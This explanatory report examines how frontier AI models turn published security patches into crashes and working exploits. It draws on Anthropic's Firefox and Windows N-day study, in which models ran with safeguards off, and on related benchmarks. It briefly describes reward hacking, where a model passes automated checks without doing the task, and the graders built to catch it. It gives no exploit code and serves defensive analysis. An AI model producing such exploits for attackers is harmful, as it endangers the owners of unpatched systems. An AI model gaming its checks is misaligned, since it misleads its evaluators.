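# AI exploitation of patched vulnerabilities: the risk from current frontier models without safeguards

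## Why does a vulnerability stay dangerous after it has been patched?

AI exploitation of patched vulnerabilities is the use of AI to attack computer systems through flaws that already have a fix. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets an attacker make a system do something it should not. The software's maker repairs the flaw with a patch, but the patch protects only the machines where it is installed, and installation can take weeks or months, or never happen. Working out an attack from a published patch used to take an expert. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that one of the company's large language models did it for some Firefox and Windows patches within hours. How much danger that adds depends a good deal on factors that predate AI, as a flaw from 2023 illustrates fairly well.

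### Citrix Bleed, from the first attack to the last open machine

Citrix's NetScaler device sits at the edge of a company's network and lets staff log in from outside. In 2023 it had a flaw, listed as CVE-2023-4966 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared catalogue of publicly known flaws. An outsider could send the device a certain kind of request and get back part of its memory, including the tokens it used to recognise users who had already logged in. An attacker with a stolen token didn't need a password or a second login step.

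Attackers had an exploit for this vulnerability before Citrix had a fix. An exploit is a program or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine or, here, another user's session. *Citrix NetScaler ADC/Gateway* (2023), by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, traced the first attacks to late August. At that point the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone finds it or uses it in an attack.

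Citrix published the patch on 10 October, which made the flaw an N-day, meaning it was publicly disclosed and had a fix that some systems had not installed. The N is the number of days since disclosure. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, gives the later dates in *Guidance for Addressing Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Vulnerability CVE-2023-4966, Citrix Bleed*. Citrix confirmed attacks on 17 October, and the next day CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

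On 23 October, researchers at the security firm Assetnote published a proof of concept (PoC), an input that triggers a vulnerability. Often a PoC only crashes the program, and turning it into an exploit can take much more work. Citrix Bleed required little more work because triggering the flaw was enough to leak the tokens. According to the timeline in Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions for CitrixBleed (CVE-2023-4966)*, a firm that monitors internet traffic saw exploitation attempts the next day, and by 28 October the researcher Kevin Beaumont was counting more than 20,000 exploited systems. Two ransomware groups, LockBit and Medusa, also exploited the flaw. CISA's *#StopRansomware* (2023) cites Boeing's own account that its parts and distribution business was one of the victims.

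The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and its installation on a given system. Even a short gap can do serious harm. Infosecurity Magazine reported that intruders were inside the systems of Xfinity, Comcast's cable brand, between 16 and 19 October, and that the breach affected 35.9 million customers. The intrusion began six days after the patch was released and a week before a proof-of-concept exploit became public. Xfinity maintained that it had patched promptly.

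Others stayed vulnerable much longer. On 14 November, five weeks after the patch, one researcher counted 10,400 servers still vulnerable. A week earlier, Beaumont had put the number at about 5,000. The two counts are hard to reconcile, but both show thousands of vulnerable machines. Some would never get a patch because Citrix had stopped supporting version 12.1 of the product, so their owners had to move to a newer version. Mandiant also warned that stolen sessions could remain valid after the update, and told owners to end every active session after installing it.

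### What a fix gives away

A patch changes a program's code, and anyone who has both the old and new versions can compare them to see where to look for the flaw. Security researchers call this patch diffing. It is easiest when the source code is public. When the maker ships only compiled programs, the analyst has to reconstruct what the code does, which is called reverse engineering, before the comparison is much use.

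Defenders use patch diffing too. Assetnote's *Citrix Bleed* (2023) describes "another round" of it on Citrix products. Citrix's bulletin had given little more than a severity score of 9.4 and a description of the flaw as a buffer-related problem that leaked sensitive information. The firm's researchers wanted to understand the flaw well enough to add a check for it to their own security product. An attacker could have started from the same bulletin and the same patched and unpatched versions of the software.

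A software maker has no obvious way to fix a flaw without helping attackers find it. If it ships the fix without mentioning it, attackers can still examine the changed code, and customers have less reason to update quickly. Holding the fix back leaves customers exposed to attackers who already know about the flaw, as some did with Citrix Bleed for six weeks. In open-source software, attackers can sometimes see a fix before users can install it. The Firefox patches that Xiao and colleagues studied were in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before they were released to users.

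A disclosed flaw can also lead attackers to new ones. Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, reviewed 24 zero-days that attackers were caught using in 2020 (*A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, 2021). Six were closely related to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, and for some of those, attackers needed to change only a line or two of an earlier exploit. Project Zero recommended more thorough patching. Until that happens, even a fully updated system is somewhat exposed to attackers who study old fixes.

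### The steps of a campaign

Building or obtaining an exploit is only one step in an attack. The attacker must also find systems that run the vulnerable version, deliver the exploit, avoid detection, and then use the access, usually for theft, extortion or spying.

Most of the work of exploiting Citrix Bleed was easy. The devices faced the internet, so researchers or anyone else could count the vulnerable ones from outside. Attackers didn't need an employee to open an attachment. Mandiant found no logs of the exploitation on the devices, so defenders had little chance of detecting it. Using the access took more work. CISA and its partner agencies describe intruders who collected further login details, moved on to other systems and relied on ordinary remote-administration software. There is a market for some of this work. Tenable explains that a ransomware group supplies the malicious software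 and the infrastructure, while "affiliates" carry out the break-ins and keep a large part of the ransom.

The 21 Windows vulnerabilities in the Anthropic study let an attacker who can already run programs on a machine take full control of it. An exploit for one of them is of little use to an attacker who has no other way in.

Xiao and colleagues argue that a shortage of expertise historically delayed building the exploit more than any other step, because few people can reverse-engineer a patch. This seems right until someone publishes working code. After that, expertise matters much less because attackers can copy the code. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), an analysis for Mandiant, lists nine vulnerabilities for which possible attacks appeared within two days of a proof of concept or exploit being published.

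But writing exploits is not the only obstacle attackers face, since published exploit code does not reliably lead to attacks. Metrick and colleagues caution that available code does not always make exploitation more likely or faster. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* summarises a later Mandiant study of 138 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023, in which analysts found no consistent relation between the release of an exploit and the timing of its use. Attackers also consider how widely a product is used and whether a break-in would pay. Making exploits easier to write therefore removes a real obstacle, but for many flaws others will remain.

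### How long attackers used to need

The best-known N-day attack is WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself between Windows machines. Microsoft had released the fix on 14 March 2017, 59 days before WannaCry struck on 12 May. In its notice for the update, *MS17-010* (2017), Microsoft warned that an attacker could run code on a server by sending it specially crafted messages. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in its *Investigation* (2017) that WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service hospitals and other services, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

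Neither the 59 days for WannaCry nor the "about two weeks" for Citrix Bleed quite measures how slow attackers once were, though the two figures are often compared for that purpose. WannaCry's makers did not work their exploit out from the patch; they used one that a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. The two weeks for Citrix Bleed run from the patch to Assetnote's *public* exploit code, and intruders had already broken into Xfinity and left by then. Time to exploit usually means the time from a vulnerability's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, which for Citrix Bleed was less than zero because attacks began before the disclosure.

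Xiao and colleagues write that 16 of 25 N-days in Mandiant's 2020 analysis took a month or more to exploit, but the figure appears to be reversed. In that analysis, Metrick and colleagues examined 60 vulnerabilities from between early 2018 and the third quarter of 2019. Attackers first exploited 42 per cent of them, or about 25, after the patch. They exploited 12 per cent of the 60 within a week of the patch and a further 15 per cent within a month. That makes about 16 exploited within a month and only about nine that took longer.

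This matters for any claim about what AI has changed, because attackers were already faster before AI than the reversed figure suggests. They exploited two of the flaws within hours of the patch. Metrick and colleagues also consider their numbers conservative, since the first attack often goes unrecorded. In Mandiant's count for 2023, as reported by CPO Magazine, attackers again exploited most N-days (56 per cent) within a month of the patch.

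The average was longer, at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, according to the security firm Duo's report on Mandiant's later work. A few very late cases can raise an average. *Think Fast* includes flaws with CVE numbers from 2010 and 2012 whose first observed exploitation came in 2019.

Published exploits followed a similar pattern to attacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched about 11,000 public exploits to CVE numbers and found that 23 per cent were published within a week of the patch and 50 per cent within a month.

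Published figures on zero-days and N-days seem to contradict each other, probably because security firms count different things. Mandiant found that most exploited vulnerabilities were zero-days, with 58 per cent in its 2020 analysis and 70 per cent for 2023. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports figures from the security firm Flashpoint that put N-days at more than 80 per cent. Mandiant classifies a flaw by its *first* known use, so Citrix Bleed remains classed as a zero-day even though ransomware groups began using it after the patch. A count of first uses will therefore understate how much harm patched flaws do.

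### Unpatched, unhardened and without safeguards

Besides patching a system, defenders can harden it, which means making it difficult to attack even if it has a flaw. Hardening includes operating system protections that make flaws harder to exploit, strong authentication, dividing the network into separate parts, and monitoring. People sometimes call any poorly protected system unhardened, including one that is missing patches, but a system can lack patches and still have these other defences, or the reverse.

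The Xfinity breach was almost entirely the result of a missing patch. The company had staff looking for security problems, and a routine security exercise found the intrusion within a week after it ended. Strong authentication would not have kept the intruders out, because the flaw let them bypass it.

In the opposite case, a firm installs every update on the day it appears but lets staff log in from the internet with only a password and keeps all its computers on one network that nobody monitors. An attacker with one stolen password would not need an N-day there.

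When WannaCry hit the NHS in 2017, every organisation it infected was running unpatched or unsupported Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so a patch was available. The National Audit Office found that managing internet-facing firewalls would also have protected these organisations, even without the patch.

Defenders therefore depend heavily on hardening where patches come late. Katie Moussouris, who runs the vulnerability-disclosure company Luta Security, argues in Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity* that patching faster is not a workable answer for most organisations, especially those that have not reduced what an attacker can reach. Citrix Bleed partly supports her argument. It defeated one kind of hardening, the second login step, but owners who could not patch at once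 could still restrict which addresses could reach the device, as Mandiant advised.

"Without safeguards" describes an AI model that someone tests or uses with some or all of its safeguards off. Safeguards are measures a developer adds to limit misuse. Anthropic lists its own as classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful requests), access controls, safety training and monitoring. It matters which safeguards are off, because a model that still refuses some requests due to its training may look less capable than it is. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, cannot keep any safeguards in place.

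"Unhardened" describes the target, and a test can vary the target's protections separately from the model's safeguards. In their Windows experiment, Xiao and colleagues turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models and tested them against Windows Server 2025. The machine lacked the patch in question but kept the Windows kernel's built-in protections, which the models also had to get past.

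## How quickly can a model turn a patch into a working exploit?

Claude Mythos Preview took just under an hour to turn one Firefox patch into a working exploit. The figure comes from an Anthropic study of 8 June 2026, in which Xiao and colleagues gave Claude models 39 recent security patches, 18 for Firefox and 21 for Windows. Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, built working exploits for 16 of them, apparently all in less than a day. The Claude models that Anthropic sells to the public, Opus and Sonnet, built very few. How far these results carry over to real attacks depends a good deal on the set-up.

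### What the models had to work with

Each of the Firefox patches fixed a flaw in SpiderMonkey, the part of the browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. Xiao and colleagues chose it because attacks on browsers most often begin there. For each patch, a model received the public change to the code, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two copies of SpiderMonkey, one from the release before the fix and one from the release with it. The model had a command line and a text editor but no internet connection, so it could not look up what others had published about the flaw.

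The researchers withheld from the models Mozilla's advisory and everything in its restricted bug records, including the reporter's demonstration of the flaw. They also removed the test Mozilla's developers wrote to check the fix. Such a test can be close to a PoC, so an attacker who finds one in the public code has an easier job than the models had.

But the models had an advantage, since they started from changes that the researchers already knew were security fixes. Someone watching Mozilla's code would first have to pick those fixes out of all the other changes. That step may not delay attackers for long. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an exploit before the patch was public, working only from a rough idea of the flaw. This is one person's account of one flaw, but it suggests that agents can find exploits with much less information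 than a patch provides.

Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The models had the compiled programs from before and after the patch, a machine-made reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, public files that give the functions' names, and Microsoft's short advisory. An attacker could have had all of this on the day Microsoft released the patch. The researchers computed the reconstructions and comparisons beforehand, which took about two hours for all the files. The models' times don't include those two hours.

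Microsoft patched all 21 Windows flaws in its January and February 2026 updates. The models' training data ended before then, so they could not have memorised an exploit. Each model could run its own code on a live copy of Windows Server 2025, as a user with few rights. The researchers had configured the machine to crash as soon as a memory error occurred, and the copies of SpiderMonkey had a similar feature. This made crashes easier to cause and to notice than on an ordinary computer.

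Xiao and colleagues do not say which safeguards they removed from the public models, so some remaining refusal training may have lowered those models' scores.

### What counted as a success

A PoC for Firefox had to crash the unpatched copy but not the patched one, which showed that the model had found the right flaw. A PoC for Windows had to crash the whole machine with the "blue screen" that appears when the core of the operating system fails.

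The requirements for an exploit were stricter. On Firefox, it had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript normally cannot reach, and again fail on the fixed copy. On Windows, it had to give a user with few rights access to SYSTEM, the account with full control of the machine.

A model can sometimes satisfy an automatic check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The random secret guards against this because a model cannot write the right answer in advance. For Windows, the researchers recompiled each submitted program and ran it on a machine the model had never touched. A separate language model then read the record of the attempt and reran the program. It looked for tricks such as replacing the Windows command that reports who is logged in, and it checked that the exploit used the assigned flaw. Language models make mistakes as graders, but the researchers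 used this one in addition to the mechanical checks. On Firefox, they also removed duplicate exploits, partly by hand.

Each model had three attempts at each patch and needed only one to succeed. Each attempt on Firefox had a budget of three million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The models then had three more attempts to build each exploit, starting from a working PoC. The published times are for the fastest attempt.

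### Crashes came quickly, even from public models

On Firefox, Opus 4.5 produced PoCs for 2 of the 18 patches, Opus 4.8 for 11 and Mythos Preview for 14. Mythos Preview produced its first PoC in about 12 minutes. Of its 14 PoCs, 13 took 40 minutes or less, and the last took roughly three hours. Opus 4.8 needed about twice as long to reach 11 PoCs as Mythos Preview did to reach 13, though its first took only eight minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*.

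Three attempts are too few to tell a reliable ability from a lucky run, so Xiao and colleagues also ran each of the three best models 50 times on every Firefox patch. Mythos Preview succeeded in all 50 runs for 7 of the 18 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for one patch. The difference may not matter much to an attacker, since low reliability mostly raises the price of an exploit, and someone who can pay for ten attempts needs only one of them to work.

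Crashes were no rarer without source code. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws. The public models were not far behind at this stage, with 15 for Opus 4.8 and 13 each for Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview produced its first Windows PoC in 31 minutes and all 18 within six hours.

### Taking control was much harder

The gap was much wider for working exploits. On Firefox, Mythos Preview built eight, Opus 4.8 built two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 built one each. The other models built none. Mythos Preview finished its first in just under an hour, including the time spent on the PoC, and all eight after roughly 12 hours. On Windows, Mythos Preview built another eight and the other models built none. Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts, obtaining some of the abilities an exploit would need, but it could not combine them.

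Anthropic had seen a similar jump in an earlier test on flaws in Firefox 147. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more runs. Xiao and colleagues suspect that language models have been able to build N-day exploits for a while, given enough time and a good enough set-up. In their view, the change is in how many exploits a model can produce and how fast.

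Judging by cost, an exploit is much harder to produce than a crash. The 18 Windows PoCs cost roughly $2,200 in API credits (what a customer pays to run a model), or about $122 each. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700, or about $1,960 each, roughly 16 times the cost of a PoC. Xiao and colleagues do not break these totals down, so it is unclear how much went on failed attempts.

A crash is much easier to produce than a working exploit. To crash a program, a model has to find the flaw and reach it with the right input, and then almost any kind of damage will do. An exploit has to produce one particular result, such as full control of the machine, while keeping the system running. Windows and modern browsers also have protections that turn many attempted takeovers into crashes. The attacker must get past these protections using only the error that the flaw allows, and some flaws may never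 allow enough. Microsoft makes the same distinction in its definitions. Triggering a flaw means reaching the vulnerable code, and even a flaw that could in principle let an outsider run programs may cause only a crash.

News reports differ on how long the Windows exploits took. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* says the longest took about 5.7 hours, while SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview finished all eight within 18 hours. Both could be right if the exploits were built one after another and 18 hours is the total, but neither outlet explains its figure.

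The study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show exactly how much time the model saves. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) cites research by the think tank RAND in which professionals took a median of 22 days to build an exploit for a zero-day. Those professionals had no patch to guide them, and the model's times cover only the flaws it managed to exploit. But the gap between weeks and hours is probably too large for these two differences to explain fully.

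### The same patches on their way to users

How much these times matter depends on how quickly the same patches reached users.

Firefox is close to the best case for defenders because it downloads updates automatically and the user only has to restart it. Yet attackers still had a median of 19 days between the public fix and the release. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview could have had its first exploit 18 days before Firefox 148 came out. Even the slowest of the eight, which took about 12 hours, would have been ready long before a typical release. During that wait, users of the standard browser could not protect themselves by updating promptly, because there was no update to install.

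Since shipping those fixes, Mozilla has shortened the wait between finishing a fix and releasing it. In *Weekly Firefox dot release schedule starting with Firefox 151*, Meehan (2026) announced three scheduled slots for smaller updates between major releases, which then came every four weeks. Mozilla had previously scheduled only one, and finished fixes could wait for weeks. TechSpot later reported a move to major releases every two weeks, with Firefox 155 due on 1 September. Many fixes should now wait days instead of weeks. But Mozilla did not relax its rules on which changes can go into the smaller updates, and it can skip a slot. An exploit that takes an hour, or even 12, to build would still usually be ready before the fix is released.

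Attackers get no such head start with Windows. Microsoft releases most fixes on the second Tuesday of each month, and customers can install them the same day. (Both companies can also release urgent fixes outside their schedules.) The delay comes after release, because organisations tend to install updates in stages in case one causes trouble. Xiao and colleagues cite Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's service for managing these stages, which they consider relatively fast. They say it typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, and it forces a restart only on day 11. They conclude that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any device had received the patch.

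That is a slight exaggeration. Under the preset schedule that Microsoft publishes for Autopatch, some devices get the patch at once:

| Group of devices | Days before the patch is available | Days allowed for installing it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 0 | 0 |
| Ring 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ring 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ring 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Last | 10 | 3 |

The exploits would be ready by the time Ring 1 gets the patch, even at SecurityWeek's 18 hours plus the two hours of preparation, so the conclusion holds for every group except the test group. A device in Ring 3 could stay vulnerable until about day 14. Organisations decide how many devices to put in each group, so we cannot confirm from the presets alone that patching 90 per cent of devices by day seven is typical.

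Part of the 11-day figure is already out of date. Since May 2026, Autopatch has by default applied security updates to eligible devices without a restart. Four large companies reached 90 per cent coverage in half the time this way, according to a Microsoft post, *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Chris_Tulip, 2026). Half a week is still much longer than the model needed.

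A month after the study, Microsoft also changed its advice. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft is rewriting Windows patch guidance because of AI* (2026), it now recommends that organisations delay an update by fewer than three days, set a deadline of at most one day, and allow no more than two days' grace. An organisation that followed this advice could still have unpatched machines for days after an exploit was ready. Many organisations are much slower. Windows Forum's *Microsoft’s 1,100-CVE Windows Update Exposes the Real Security Risk* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that fewer than half of the business devices it sampled had installed an update two weeks after release.

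### Microsoft's exploitability ratings

Microsoft's Exploitability Index helps organisations decide which patches to install first by rating each flaw as "exploitation detected", "more likely", "less likely" or "unlikely". Microsoft had put 14 of the 21 flaws in the study into the two lowest categories. Mythos Preview produced PoCs for 13 of those 14, and a full exploit for one in the lowest category. Xiao and colleagues infer that the ratings suit human researchers and may have to change as models like Mythos Preview spread. A commentator in Help Net Security's *Record Microsoft Patch Tuesday, fresh zero-day* likewise describes the index as a system for humans, not for advanced AI models.

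The 13 PoCs crashed Windows in a laboratory, which does not contradict Microsoft's rating of those flaws as "exploitation unlikely". The rating means that working exploits are unlikely to turn up in real attacks, and Microsoft's definition allows that someone might release code that triggers the flaw. Mythos Preview crashed Windows with a larger share of the low-rated flaws (13 of 14) than of the others (5 of 7). The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that the ratings never indicated how easily someone could trigger a flaw.

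The exploit for a flaw in the lowest category is better evidence, but it is only one case. Xiao and colleagues do not report how many of the other seven exploits were for flaws rated "less likely". That number would be a fairer test of the ratings.

Their criticism does apply to one part of the index. Microsoft bases a rating partly on how costly and unreliable building an exploit would be, and it may rate exploitation as less likely because writing the code would take expertise or careful timing. If a model can supply the expertise for about $2,000, the need for expertise is a much weaker reason for that rating.

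The other basis for a rating is attackers' recent behaviour, which may change more slowly. In September 2026, CyberScoop quoted Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which the security company Trend Micro runs to collect reports of flaws. Childs wrote that AI-assisted discovery of flaws showed no sign of slowing, but that he had not "yet" seen a matching spike in active exploits.

Microsoft can also misjudge a flaw when it already has an exploit for it. Zero Day Initiative's *The August 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) told readers to ignore Microsoft's rating for a flaw in the Exchange email server, because the programme had given Microsoft working exploits. Such errors matter because Microsoft tells customers that they can install updates with the lowest rating last. If a model can exploit one of those flaws, many machines will probably still be vulnerable.

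### Could one person without expertise do this?

Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person without special training could now exploit a month's patches in an afternoon for only a few thousand dollars, but their results support only part of this conclusion.

"A month's patches" overstates the result. The 21 Windows flaws came from two months in which Microsoft fixed 172 flaws across its products, going by the monthly counts in Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits AI is exploiting Windows 11 bugs in hours* (2026). Mythos Preview exploited eight. The researchers did not try most of the 172 because they tested only one type of flaw, for which they could check success automatically. Microsoft's monthly updates have also become much larger, with 1,413 fixes in October 2026 according to *Microsoft's October Patch Tuesday Squashes 1,413 Bugs As AI Supercharges Security Hardening* (Harper, 2026).

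An attacker would have no use for most of those. But the eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 and the eight Firefox exploits took 12 hours, so it would be more accurate to say that a model can often build one useful exploit in an afternoon for about $2,000.

Whether the operator needs expertise is harder to judge, because the study included no one without it. Anthropic's researchers chose the flaws, set up a machine with exactly the right version of Windows for each one, prepared the reconstructed code and wrote the checks. For Firefox, they reused a test system from earlier work with Mozilla. But they deliberately gave the models only basic tools, and the models built the exploits without human help. Someone with ordinary technical skills could perhaps copy much of the set-up, or get a model to build it.

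Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page similarly reports that engineers at the company with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. But engineers at an AI company are not typical novices, and the anecdote doesn't show how often such attempts fail. Anthropic expects the expertise needed to drop significantly as such models spread, and cites academic tests such as ExploitBench.

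*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) puts more weight on the user's expertise. It argues that Mythos Preview probably does worst by itself on systems such as older embedded devices, but could still be dangerous there when used by an attacker who knows the field. Xiao and colleagues expect cheap exploits to leave industrial control systems, medical devices and other slow-to-patch equipment even more exposed, but they tested only Firefox and Windows. Attackers may still need an expert to exploit older and more unusual equipment.

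The exploits would also be only part of a full attack. The researchers tested SpiderMonkey as a separate program, without the rest of the browser. Firefox confines the code that runs web pages, so an attacker who takes over SpiderMonkey normally needs another flaw to reach the rest of the computer. Help Net Security reports that Mythos Preview has combined several flaws in attacks on browsers, so it may be able to do this too, but the June study did not measure it. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker already has access to the machine.

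Xiao and colleagues reply that building the exploit was the step of an attack most limited by scarce skill. That is a good answer when the attacker can already do the other steps. A ransomware affiliate who has entered a company's network with a stolen password would find a $2,000 route to full control of a machine very useful, but a beginner would lack the access needed to run the same exploit.

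In June, a beginner could not have used Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it to the public. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* adds that a later version, Mythos 5, was available only to institutions that Anthropic had selected. Opus 4.8 was available to the public, but it built its two Firefox exploits, and none for Windows, with safeguards off, and ordinary customers cannot turn them off. But attackers can also use other developers' models. Ezra and Zhang describe a single operator who, in August 2026, used a cheap open-weight model and two flaws disclosed four days earlier to go from an empty workspace to a first break-in in under four hours.

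## Do other models and other tests show the same ability?

Other developers' models can also build exploits for patched flaws. In May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came closest to Mythos Preview, but how close depended on the test. In a test that kept the target's defences on, Mythos Preview took control with 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 with one. In another test, which switched the main defences off, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of 898 flaws and GPT-5.5 with 120. Success rates in earlier studies ranged from 13 to 87 per cent, largely because the studies set the models very different tasks.

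### GPT-4 and the 87 per cent

The best-known early figure comes from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. ("One-day" here means an N-day.) They collected 15 disclosed flaws in open-source software, mostly websites and web tools, and gave GPT-4 the public description of each. A program of only 91 lines made GPT-4 an agent by letting it use tools such as a terminal and a web search, read the results and choose its next step. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87 per cent. GPT-3.5 and eight open-source models exploited none.

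GPT-4 had five attempts at each flaw. A single attempt succeeded 40 per cent of the time, and each successful exploit cost about $8.80. Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the 15 flaws, even with five attempts.

Fifteen flaws is a very small sample, and Fang and colleagues had to leave out any they could not reproduce. Rohlf (2024), in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, criticised the sample, but his more damaging objection was that GPT-4 could have looked up exploits with its web search. He found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them a few lines long and all linked from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. When he gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw and no web search, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained. Fang and colleagues had not released their code or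 GPT-4's output, so Rohlf could not check how often it had copied an exploit.

Rohlf seems right that the study doesn't show GPT-4 writing its own exploits. It does show that a model could find and use published material without help, and an attacker's model could do the same. But attackers need little expertise once working code is public, so the result is weak evidence about whether models can do the harder task of writing an exploit from a patch.

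### Was it 13 per cent or 25?

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), by a group that overlapped with the first, tested agents on 40 critical flaws in web applications. An agent succeeded if it achieved any of eight goals, such as reading a secret table in the database or logging in as the administrator. All the agents ran on GPT-4o.

People usually quote the best CVE-Bench result as 13 per cent, but the paper contradicts itself about what that figure measures. Its introduction gives 13 per cent for agents that had a description of the flaw, while its results section gives 13 per cent without a description and 25 per cent with one. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper that lists published CVE-Bench scores, puts the original best at 12.5 per cent with a description and 10 per cent without, which supports the introduction's figure.

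By February 2026 the reported score had risen to 90 per cent. *CyberEvolver* takes that number from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety report published with the model. Such a large rise in eleven months probably reflects real progress, but the comparison is imperfect. OpenAI used the first version of CVE-Bench, without the corrections made after auditing found faults in how it judged success.

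Agents could also pass without exploiting the flaw they had been given. In one case, Zhu and colleagues described a flaw in a payroll program to an agent, but the agent broke in through an easier flaw in the login form. That would be just as useful to a real attacker, but counting it as a pass makes the score too high as a measure of N-day exploitation.

### From a patch to a crash

*Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is an academic study much like Anthropic's N-day study. It gave two OpenAI models the patches for 100 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. All the flaws were known to be exploitable, because they came from a Google programme that rewards researchers for demonstrating kernel exploits. The models could read the source code and run the unpatched kernel, but they had no internet access. To succeed, a model had to crash the kernel with a program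 running outside it, so the study tested whether models could produce PoCs, not exploits.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max crashed the kernel with 56 of the 100 flaws, and GPT-5.1 Codex, on a lower reasoning setting, did so with 47. Codex Max's successful attempts took 12 minutes and cost about $2.50 on average. When the researchers ran Codex Max again on all 100 flaws, it succeeded with 52, including seven it had missed the first time. They then kept retrying the flaws it had not yet succeeded with, and the total stopped rising at 64.

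In most of the lasting failures that Pu and colleagues examined by hand, the model had misidentified what the patch fixed. Both models also did much worse on race conditions, which are flaws that appear only when two operations happen with specific timing. The stronger model succeeded on 29 per cent of race conditions and 64 per cent of the other flaws.

The researchers also removed parts of the set-up to see which mattered. Without a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, the models did almost as well. Shorter instructions or fewer command-line tools made no statistically significant difference either. Removing the commit message, a developer's note explaining a change to the code, had the largest effect, lowering the models' scores to 39 and 36.

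Fixing flaws quietly, with a vague message about each change, would probably stop some attempts to exploit them. But a model that can crash 39 of 100 kernels from the code changes alone is still very useful to an attacker.

### Why the web results look so much worse

In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reported far lower success on websites. They screened 20 agent programs on three flaws, then tested the best three on 80 flaws, using models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each agent received an application's source code and a description of the flaw. It had to get the application running, locate the flaw and write a PoC that triggered it. The best combination of program and model, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, did this for 22.5 per cent of the flaws within three attempts.

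Many agents failed before they reached the flaw. They had trouble with applications that need a database and several other services running together. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced none of the SQL injection flaws, which involve a database, but it reproduced 63 per cent of the flaws of one type in JavaScript libraries, which it only had to install.

Even when Liu and colleagues supplied a working application and the flaw's exact location, only 21 per cent of that combination's PoCs triggered the flaw, though 70 per cent ran without errors. Success also fell by more than a third when the agents had incomplete login details. The researchers had barred the agents from using a browser, which made logging in harder than it would be for an attacker.

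The failures to set up an application are weak evidence about real attacks, because the victim is already running it. An attacker may still want a private copy to practise on, though. The login failures matter more, because many real flaws are reachable only by someone with an account.

Other work supports the idea that set-up explains much of the difference between studies. In *FORGE*, Shaikh (2026) had a model write a small new application around each vulnerable software package instead of using the original application. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 then triggered 68 per cent of 603 flaws, at $1.50 per flaw. They triggered 96.5 per cent of the flaws for which the new application worked. But the new applications were deliberately easy to attack. For instance, they displayed error messages that a careful developer would hide. An earlier system, CVE-GENIE, had to work with the original software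 and, by Shaikh's account, reproduced 51 per cent of 841 flaws.

### Where models get stuck

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measured 16 separate abilities on the way from a patch to full control of a program, because counting only crashes doesn't show how close a model is to a working exploit. The test used 41 patched flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model received the patch, a short description and the source code, and had 300 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one use of a tool. V8 kept all the defences it has in the real browser.

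The 16 abilities fall into five levels:

- running the code that the patch changed
- triggering the flaw
- reading and changing memory inside V8's "heap sandbox", a closed-off area meant to contain the damage from such flaws
- reading and changing memory outside it
- taking control of what the program does, including running the attacker's own code

Ordinary programs checked each ability, mostly with random values that a model could not guess, so the scores don't depend on a language model's judgement.

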